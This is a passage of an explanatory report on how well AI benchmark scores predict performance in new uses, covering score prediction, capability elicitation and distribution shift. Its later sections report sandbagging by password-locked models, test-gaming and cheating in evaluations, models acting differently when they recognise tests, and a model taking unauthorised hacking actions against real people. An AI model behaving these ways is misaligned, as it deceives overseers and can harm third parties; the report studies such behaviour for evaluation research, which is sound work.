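### One factor, three factors, or mostly size

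Psychologists use factor analysis on intelligence tests to look for a few hidden quantities that would explain why many scores rise and fall together. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues applied it to 29 language models and 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a single dominant factor across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) report in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that this factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance. If that held everywhere, the hospital could learn from one good test most of what it would learn from the other eleven.

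Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that the general factor largely reflected model size, measured by the number of parameters. Human test-takers don't differ in size to a comparable degree. Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles, which ranged from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64, with individual correlations ranging from 0.11 to 0.93. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average fell to 0.48 and a few correlations became slightly negative.

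Kearns then built what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model, in which size feeds into several abilities and the abilities produce the scores. In simplified form:

$$\text{ability}_{kj} = w_k \log n_j + \varepsilon_{kj}, \qquad \text{score}_{ij} = \sum_k L_{ik}\,\text{ability}_{kj} + e_{ij}$$

Here n is the number of parameters in model j, w is how strongly ability k grows with model size, and L is how much task i relies on ability k. The last term in each equation covers everything else, including measurement error. A conventional factor analysis of the same data had produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. The new model, which also rescaled the scores, attributed 41 and 36 per cent to two factors and 14 per cent to a third. Kearns interprets the largest as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning with some grasp of meaning,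 and the smallest as keeping track of many steps.

To compare the approaches, Kearns withheld each set of puzzles in turn, fitted the prediction to the lowest 80 per cent of scores on it, and predicted the top 20 per cent. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for an existing method based on principal components (a close relative of factor analysis), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Predicting from size alone gave an error of 3.56. So although size explains a good part of why scores are correlated, a model's scores on other tasks add useful information beyond its size.

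It is less clear that these abilities fall into the same groups as human abilities. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) written versions of 13 tasks from psychology laboratories. They sorted the tasks into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control. They then tested whether scores on the other tasks in a group helped to predict scores on the remaining task, for model families left out when fitting the predictor. Including those scores improved prediction by about 3 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of all 600,600 ways to sort the tasks into groups of the same sizes, nearly 15 per cent did at least as well.

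Hou and colleagues checked whether their test could detect a real effect by simulating scores with groups about as distinct as in one of their human samples. In 97 of 100 simulations, the true grouping beat at least 95 per cent of the random ones. They caution that their result does not show that the psychologists' groups are equivalent to random ones, and they tested only text versions of these tasks. But the result weakens the analogy with medical exams, because examiners' knowledge of which skills go together in people may not apply to language models.

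### Filling in a table of scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos made the largest-scale version of this argument for current models. They gathered published scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards, merged near-duplicates, and dropped any model with fewer than 15 scores and any benchmark with fewer than 8. This left a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in only 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3 per cent). They wanted to know whether a simple rule could predict the missing scores.

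Their rule first stretches the scale. A percentage score s becomes log(s/(100 − s)), so that going from 90 to 99 per cent counts for slightly more than going from 50 to 90. After putting all benchmarks on a common scale, they predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x}_m + \bar{x}_b - \bar{x} + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

The first three terms combine the model's average, the benchmark's average and the overall average. The last two adjust for how well a particular model suits a particular benchmark. Each multiplies one of the model's two numbers (u) by one of the benchmark's two (v). These numbers are chosen to best fit the known cells, with a penalty for large values. A table built from two such products is called a rank-2 matrix.

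They chose two products because, when they hid known scores and tried to recover them with different numbers of factors, the error was lowest at two. They also looked at blocks of the table with no gaps, and two factors explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in each. This is weaker evidence than the hidden-score test because the blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent directions.

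The stronger of the two factors orders models by general capability, and all 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction. The other factor separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research, and doesn't rank models by strength. When half of each model's scores were hidden, the method predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Some of that error is unavoidable, because repeat runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points and changing the testing software can shift a score by more than 5.

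Zeng and Papailiopoulos then asked which few benchmarks best predict the others. They added one at a time, each time keeping the benchmark that reduced the error most. The best five were GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). Predicting from these five gave a median error of 3.93 points over the whole table, and a cheaper set of five gave 4.55.

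The median error of 3.93 makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. The researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they say readers should not expect the same figure from a fixed set of five on fresh data. They also counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. This lowers the median, but those scores make up at most 16 per cent of the table, so they don't account for most of the result.

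A harder test used 27 models released after the period covered by the training data. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos fitted the rule only to older models, revealed a few of the new model's scores at random, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Known scores again counted as zero error, which lowers the ten-score figure a great deal but has little effect on the one-score figure. If a new model has 25 published scores and the researchers reveal ten, 40 per cent of the errors are zero before anything is predicted, so the median falls among the most accurate sixth of the real predictions.

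The 9.20 is also the figure closest to the hospital's position, because it applies when a prediction has only one narrow result and the pattern in older models to go on. If such a prediction puts a model at 80 per cent on another benchmark, the true score could easily be 71 or 89, and half of all predictions miss by more than that. The prediction is still informative, and four more scores from different benchmarks roughly halve the error. The hospital's own score would probably be less informative than a typical benchmark's, because it is close to 100 per cent, where strong and very strong models get similar scores.

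Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether predicting a benchmark score depends on having other scores from the same category, such as mathematics. For each of 43 benchmarks, they hid all the others in its category and predicted its score from the rest. This had no detectable effect on the error (p = 0.83 by one measure and 0.73 by another). The error clearly went up when they instead hid the benchmarks whose scores correlated most strongly with the target's, whatever their subject.

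This suggests that a test in one subject can be informative about a quite different one, but it also makes it hard to tell which ability explains the prediction. If other mathematics benchmarks add nothing detectable to the prediction of a mathematics score, the table gives little evidence of a separate mathematical ability, and the prediction probably depends on the model's general level plus a few strong correlations. The other mathematics benchmarks may still have an effect too small for this test to detect.

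The method's error also varied about 40-fold between models. It was larger for weaker models, for models that do not reason at length before answering, and for those with no close peer in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos offer a way to judge which predictions are reliable, based on the amount of relevant data and how much different prediction methods disagree. The median error was 1.83 points on the fifth of predictions rated safest. They did not test some fields, including speech, robotics and scientific simulators.

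### Predicting a task that no model has tried

The hospital cannot use this method on its dosing questions because the table has no column for them. The table includes only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models. A prediction for a new use has to start from the characteristics of the task.

A language model can try to predict scores from a description of the task. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and wrote a description of each task, leaving out its name and the results. GPT-5 then guessed the scores. On the 1,523 results from 2025, its guesses were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the overall average. Seven doctoral students who tried a small sample were off by 19.6. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two versions of a task would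 be harder, which may help a hospital decide where to test first, but an error of 15 points is far too large for deciding whether to trust a dose recommended by a model.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the task much more precisely in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. They also predict results on individual questions, because an average score is little help in judging those. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, for example, but that average doesn't show how its chances differed between the easiest question and the hardest.

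The method rates questions on 18 scales, each for one kind of demand that a question can make. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Levels range from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. For example, a story in which Sally looks for her marble in the wrong place because Anne moved it while she was out may be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model assigns the levels, using written instructions that define each one with examples. Zhou and colleagues compared the model's ratings with people's and then had it rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which gave nearly 290,000 ratings.

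The scale for the amount of material accounts for a common way of making benchmarks look harder, which is to put more into each question. Suppose a question contains ten easy sums and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each sum right 99 per cent of the time, independently, will pass about 90 per cent of such questions. Its average score is lower than it would be if each sum were marked separately, although its arithmetic is no worse. Zhou and colleagues also rate how hard it is to guess the answer, since a model can get multiple-choice questions right by luck.

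To profile a model, they run it on the rated questions and plot how its success falls as the demand on each scale rises. The curves give 18 ability levels, so in the psychometric formula each model now has 18 values of θ and each question has 18 values of b. In one of their simplified examples, a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2, and its surplus on the third scale does not make up for that.

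To make predictions, they use an "assessor", a simple program that learns from past questions how the demand levels relate to success, then estimates the chance that a model will answer a new question correctly. They tested it on 15 language models. It did better than predictors that used only the question's text, either through embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) or through a fine-tuned language model. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and whole benchmarks missing from its training data, which is the kind of prediction the hospital needs.

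The profiles also suggest that a single ability is not enough to explain models' scores. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason at length improved quantitative and logical reasoning. This is compatible with the strong general factor in the score tables, because most benchmarks mix several demands, and averaging over their questions hides differences that matter on individual questions.

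The 1,000 letters test only the low levels of these scales. The penicillin question might need level 2 comprehension, a little medical knowledge and no arithmetic, whereas a dosing question might need level 3 arithmetic, level 4 medical knowledge and the judgment to notice a missing weight. A thousand right answers at low levels show that the model can meet low demands, but not at what level its performance drops. The hospital would learn more from 50 questions at each of several levels than from another 1,000 letters, even if all the questions were about letters. A test on one use can therefore provide evidence about performance on others if it covers a wide range of demands.

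This depends on the scales including every demand that matters. They come largely from research on human and animal abilities, and may not capture what makes a task hard for a language model. For example, when an impatient doctor keeps insisting on the wrong dose, the model's response depends on its tendencies as much as its abilities, and ability scales are not designed to measure tendencies.

### What a predicted score leaves open

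All these methods predict how often a model is right, and even a good prediction of that is very coarse compared with the penicillin test. An error of four percentage points is 40 answers in 1,000, whereas the clean run of letters gave a limit of about 3 in 1,000. If Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method predicts a score of 97 per cent on dosing, the model might really score 93, and the median error doesn't show how large the worst errors are. A predicted score also doesn't show which answers will be wrong, and two models that score 97 per cent may fail on quite different patients.

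Defenders of score prediction can reply that they never meant it to certify safety. Zeng and Papailiopoulos offer it as a way to decide which tests are worth running, and say that a predictable benchmark can still show where a model fails. The hospital could use a low forecast to rule a model out, but not a high one to approve it. If the forecast for dosing is 60 per cent, plus or minus ten points, a pharmacist doesn't need to work on a full test, but the test is still necessary if the forecast is 97 per cent.

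Another objection is that the correlations look strong because the models differ so much in ability. The table runs from Llama 3.2 1B, which can run on a phone, to GPT-5.5, and the large models beat the small ones at nearly everything. Suppose a score is the sum of a general level, which two tasks share, and a part specific to each task, which has a variance of 1. If the general level has a variance of 4 across all models, the two tasks correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Among the few leading models that a hospital would consider, the general level might have a variance of only 0.25. The correlation would then be 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, even though the tasks are the same.

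The same problem affects rankings. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method ranked them correctly 92 per cent of the time. Across all pairs without a tie, it was right 84 per cent of the time. Many of these pairs combined a strong model with a weak one, so the method will probably be less accurate for a buyer choosing between two similar models.

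A model's general level of ability is a real property, and a hospital that knows little about a model does learn something about its dosing from a high score elsewhere, whatever the reason for the correlation. Size also doesn't explain all of the correlation. Kearns still found an average correlation of 0.48 after allowing for it, and Hou and colleagues still found two shared dimensions. But these results support only the modest claim that models good at one thing tend to be good at others. That isn't enough for the hospital to conclude from its own model's skill at letters that the model is also good at doses.

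Predicting a model's performance on one task from its score on another is riskiest when the model was trained specifically for the tested task. A supplier could fine-tune a small model on 50,000 discharge letters until it reads them as well as the best models in the world. Its performance on dosing would not improve as much, and a predictor fitted to ordinary models would greatly overestimate it. Developers who train towards popular benchmarks create a milder form of the same problem. Adding scores from unrelated tasks would quickly reveal the specialisation, but the hospital would then no longer be relying on one narrow test.

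A table of benchmarks can only show how well benchmarks predict each other. It contains the tests that developers chose to publish. These have tidy questions and known answers, and they may share features that hospital work lacks. Freiesleben's approach requires a separate check that scores are associated with success at the actual job, such as filling in tax forms. Only 31 per cent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison with a more realistic setting, so for most of them, evidence of a link to practice has to come from watching people use the model.

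## Experiments on drawing out what a model can do

Every benchmark score comes from a model with a particular prompt, set of tools and amount of computation, and another tester might have got a different score from the same weights. If the hospital's model gets 40 of 100 dosing questions wrong, those questions may be too hard for it, or it may only have needed a prompt reminding it to check the units or an interface that doesn't cut off long calculations.

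Anthropic had teams use Claude Mythos 5.2 to prepare reports on biological research, and graders marked the reports. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as the widely available Fable 5.2, but with looser safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic attributed some of the weaknesses to the model's judgment, but the teams also had serious operational problems, which it traced to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model. The low scores alone don't show how much better the teams would have done with tools that worked.

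Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For translating French words into English, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French-English dictionary is not. A low score shows that the model did not exhibit the capability with the prompts the testers tried, but the model may still possess it, because testers can't try every reasonable prompt.

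### What raises a score

The easiest method is to reword the prompt or add solved examples to it, but the results are erratic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested several language models with sixteen system prompts, some of them deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Irrelevant prompts sometimes raised scores, and different models responded to different prompts, so testers could not find the best wording on one model and reuse it on another.

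Trying many prompts can also produce a gain that isn't real. Suppose sixteen prompts make no difference, the model gets half of all questions right, and testers try each prompt on its own set of 100 questions. Scores will vary by about 5 points through chance, and the best of the sixteen scores will on average be nearly 9 points too high. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another.

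Tools and scaffolding can add more. Scaffolding is the program around a model that splits a job into steps, runs the tools the model calls and feeds back the results. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues argued that such additions could improve models significantly without expensive retraining. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that scaffolding remained a key factor in advancing frontier AI, and that search and code execution made models more useful for designing biological experiments and materials. The gain depends on what limits the model. A calculator would correct the hospital model's arithmetic but would not make it request a patient's missing weight.

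More computation also helps more in some jobs than in others, so the best performance a model can reach with the same amount of computation differs by job. A model that solves a problem on one try in ten has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.65. A programmer whose software can check each answer automatically gets the full benefit of the extra tries, while a ward doctor who receives ten different doses and cannot tell which is right gets none.

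Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and even a tiny amount can raise its scores. Taylor and colleagues trained ordinary models on a single worked solution from a stronger model. One gained 10 percentage points on hard science questions, and another gained 10 points on reasoning puzzles. The second model gained just as much on the puzzles when the solution came from a coding benchmark. This is some evidence that abilities testers bring out on one task can show up on another, though the training probably taught a general habit, such as answering carefully and in the right format, more than any knowledge of puzzles.

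Some such gains come from training that teaches a model the answer rather than drawing out an ability it already had. At noughts and crosses, training on one demonstration raised the scores of most of the models to nearly 100 per cent, because the computer opponent always played the same moves and a model could win by repeating the game it had seen.

A model may also score low because it refuses the task. Developers avoid this problem by testing a version of the model with less safety training, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes. On a test of planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign, such a version of Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5. The released version's score would have reflected both its ability and its tendency to refuse.

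### Hiding an ability and looking for it

Testers rarely know how much ability they have missed, so Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose hidden ability they could measure. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The researchers could then try to bring out the ability without the password and compare the result with the models' score when given the password.

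Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, possibly because a single letter carries much less information than a worked solution. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance stayed well below the true level no matter how many the researchers used. This is a problem when the model being tested is more capable than whatever produced the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and say their result weakens the conclusions that such tests can support.

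The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers without showing it demonstrations. This often recovered most of the hidden ability. It fails when the model never produces a right answer, because there is nothing to reward. That happened to some extent with mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that was very bad at the subject.

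Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) also studied elicitation with password-locked models. AISI then ran a contest based on the idea, with Taylor and colleagues on both teams. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find out which ones were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, and on which tests. Two of the models were sandbagging. The other three were ordinary models, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

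The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, changing prompts and using probes, which are simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified one model out of five correctly and accused all three innocent ones. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two out of five right, still slightly worse than tossing a coin. After the game, the two teams worked out together how each method had fared:

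| Method | Model that underperformed on many tests | Model that underperformed on one hacking test | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious failures | Frequent false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Smaller gains than some ordinary models | Somewhat larger gains, but no clear separation | Gains often just as large |
| Probes | Correct warning on many tests | No useful signal | Several false alarms |
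| Training on one solution to the tested task | Full performance restored | Gain of about 35 points | Gains of 10 points on some tests |
| Training on a different task | Large gains in most cases | Ability stayed hidden | Gains of 10 points in one case |

Training on the tested task brought out everything both sandbagging models could do, but the blue team ran out of time before trying it on the hacking test. This training also raised some ordinary models' scores, so a gain did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The size of the gain also did not show how much the model had hidden. The password raised the second model's hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain must have come from something else.

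This is fairly good news for a buyer. A hospital that wants the model's best performance on one task can train the model on that task without learning whether it was holding back. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes two practical obstacles. Outside testers often can't train the model, and perfect demonstrations may be hard to produce for messy, open-ended work. These models also may not resemble the ones people worry about. A password is a simple trigger, and a model that held back for its own reasons might be harder to unlock, or easier to catch if it wrote down its plans. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this with small models that had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount.

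### A ceiling for one use

The password experiments also show when elicitation in one use carries over to another. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on problems from a single subject and found that the hidden performance usually came back in the other subjects too, in many cases even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject where the model's performance had never been suppressed did little to restore its performance in the others. Similarly, AISI's selective model had no suppressed performance on most tests, so training on those tests did not reveal what it could do on the hacking test.

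Work on the letters will therefore improve the hospital's dosing results only to the extent that the same problem was limiting both. If the model was answering carelessly everywhere, a prompt that makes it careful with letters may also help with doses. But if it reads letters perfectly and fails at doses because it needs a drug database, the hospital won't discover that by working on its letter-reading system. The hospital would have found the best the model can do with letters, while a company that sells dosing software will look for the best it can do with doses, using pharmacists' worked examples and a budget suited to the task.

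If a model works out even one difficult dose unaided, the ability is in its weights, and anyone who builds on them can try to use it. A failure shows only that the prompts, tools and training the hospital tried didn't draw the ability out. Greenblatt and colleagues note that even fine-tuning tests like theirs don't estimate what a model could do with tools, in an agent's scaffolding, or after a very large training run that teaches it something new. To argue that a model lacks an ability, a tester needs to draw out what it can do at least as well as any later user will, including in uses the tester may never have heard of.

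Testers sometimes can't find the upper limit of a model's abilities even in the field they know best. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests before, and METR concluded that it could not set an upper limit with the 38 tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

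One success proves an ability only if somebody has checked how the model achieved it, because a model may appear to complete a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports such cheating in all of its capability evaluations. More elicitation can make the problem slightly worse. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models tended weakly to exploit flaws more often when they reasoned for longer, though the effect differed a lot between models.

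### When the model recognises the test

A password-locked model underperforms because researchers trained it to. A model might also behave differently in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability usually called *evaluation awareness*. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes awareness that a model writes in its reasoning from awareness that researchers can find only in its internal activity.

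Models are often aware that they are being tested without saying so in writing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe would pick the test more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found that this kind of awareness rose steadily with size across 15 models. Yet in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, most of the open-weight models almost never wrote that they were being tested.

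AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers its tests of models before release. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, could solve problems that would take a strong school competitor about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. As models need less written reasoning, the lack of any mention of a test in that reasoning becomes weaker evidence that the model hasn't noticed the test.

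Anthropic used a narrower measure than AISI. Its investigators reviewed transcripts from an automated audit of behaviour, using tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with AISI's 96 per cent, which counts every run in which the model even considered that it might be in a test. And as cheema complains, Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

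### Whether noticing a test changes anything

A person who knows that a driving test is a driving test may still drive the same way afterwards. Anthropic asks this of its models: the constitution it trains Claude on encourages it to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A little algebra shows what would have to go wrong. Suppose a model believes it is in a test in a share *a* of test runs and a share *r* of real ones, and that it misbehaves at a rate *m₁* when it believes this and *m₀* when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between test and use, then

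$$\text{misbehaviour in use} - \text{misbehaviour in test} = (a - r)(m_0 - m_1)$$

The test misleads only if both brackets differ from zero. The first bracket is small if the model suspects a test even in real work, and the second is zero if the model acts the same whether or not it suspects a test. AISI's 96 per cent is at most an estimate of *a* and does not measure the other three quantities.

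Experiments on the second bracket disagree, apparently because they measured different things. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the models' answers. Schoen and colleagues (2025) made similar changes but measured covert actions, which a model takes without its user's knowledge, and found that the rate changed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker who worked on that study says that covert behaviour increased when the team removed the remarks. Similarly, when researchers at Anthropic suppressed signs of awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some of the scenarios designed to tempt it.

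These results are compatible. A question has the same right answer whether or not it is part of a test, so a model trying to answer correctly has no reason to change its answer when it recognizes a test. But that recognition could affect whether the model cheats when it appears to be unobserved. Knecht and colleagues may also have deleted the remark without removing the model's recognition that it was being tested. The null result is therefore more reassuring about tests of ability than about tests of propensity.

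The largest effect so far comes from a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 per cent of runs to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. If Fable 5.2 recognised 96 per cent of tests unaided, suspected a test in 10 per cent of real work, and responded to recognising a test as it did to being told, the formula would give a gap of 0.86 × 27, or about 23 percentage points. For Fable 5.1 the gap would be about 3 points. But the experiment used only one task, and being told outright is a much stronger cue than a suspicion.

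Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking skills in a setup where the model could reach the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated too. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a belief that it was only in a test can't fully explain its behaviour. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions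 a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model wrote so often about being tested that Apollo did not think the tests had produced much evidence. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the passage from Anthropic's documentation that reports this.

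A sceptical review of 19 studies, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), rated the case that models have situational awareness, a broader ability that includes recognising tests, as "weakly implausible". It argues that studies of situational awareness have trouble telling self-knowledge from memorised text, and that none of the studies reviewed would transfer well to real use. However, its evidence stops at models from mid-2025, and when a model writes that an evaluator is reading its reasoning, that is hard to dismiss as a measurement error. The review's doubt about whether findings from artificial settings apply to real use has held up better, and it also applies to peralice's single task.

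Narrow tests have an advantage here because they can be made to look like real use. A model recognises a test by its oddities, and the hospital can remove most of them by replaying real letters through the same system that staff will use. Even small changes may help. *Rephrasing Reduces Eval Awareness* reports preliminary work in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally failed to recognise mathematics questions as tests once they had been reworded. Replay gets harder as a system can take more actions. If the dosing adviser can also order drugs, the hospital has to give it a simulated pharmacy during the test, including stock and replies, and a capable model may well notice that the pharmacy isn't real.

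## Experiments that change the conditions after the test

Replaying last year's letters keeps the hospital's test close to present use, but it can't show what would happen if the letters changed. Researchers study this by testing a model, changing something and testing again. In some experiments they change only the inputs or the surroundings. In others they give the model one narrow fault, such as writing unsafe code, and look for effects on its other work.

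### The same task in a new place

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets in which the training and test data come from different places, times or groups of people. Standard models did worse after the change on all ten. Five of the results give an idea of the range:

| Task | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | The hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
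| Naming animals in wildlife photographs | The camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs of fields | The region and season | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Spotting toxic comments | From all comments to those about the worst-served demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Completing computer code | The software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The scores are percentages of different measures, so they are comparable only within a row.

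A lower score in a new place may mean only that the new inputs are harder, not that the change hurt the model. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to tell apart where the crop grows densely. Koh and colleagues checked this by training another model on photographs from both the old and the new regions and scoring it on the new ones. It reached 63.3, so a model could learn the new fields, and most of the gap came from the original model's unfamiliarity with them. The tissue-slide figures don't separate the two explanations.

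The ten datasets also don't show how large a drop to expect from an ordinary change. Koh and colleagues chose them because the drops were large, and left out several real changes that caused little or no drop, including driving photographs from new locations and Yelp reviews by new users. If a hospital wants to pass its letter-reading system to a neighbouring hospital, the table shows that the system could lose 20 points there, but not whether that is likely.

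### Models that tie on the test

Two models with equal test scores can perform differently when conditions change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained one image classifier 50 times on the same data, varying only the random numbers used in training. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but may behave differently elsewhere.

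They found the same thing in a medical program that looks for diabetic eye disease. Ten versions of the program differed only in the random starting point of their last stage of training. Their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. There were only 287 photographs from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the smaller sample didn't easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

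Underspecification can also affect tendencies. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then had each version rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. Across versions, the correlation between the gap in these two ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some versions therefore relied on gender much more than others, even though they scored about the same on the ordinary test.

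Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on familiar and changed data. For many kinds of change, accuracy on the familiar data predicted accuracy on the changed data almost perfectly. A straight line accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation across 1,060 models tested on two collections of small photographs, and for 98.4 per cent when the changed data were satellite images from later years.

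The lines appear once the accuracies are on a stretched scale, much like the one that Zeng and Papailiopoulos used for benchmark scores. In the simplest mathematical model that Miller and colleagues offer for the pattern,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after}) \approx s \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy before})$$

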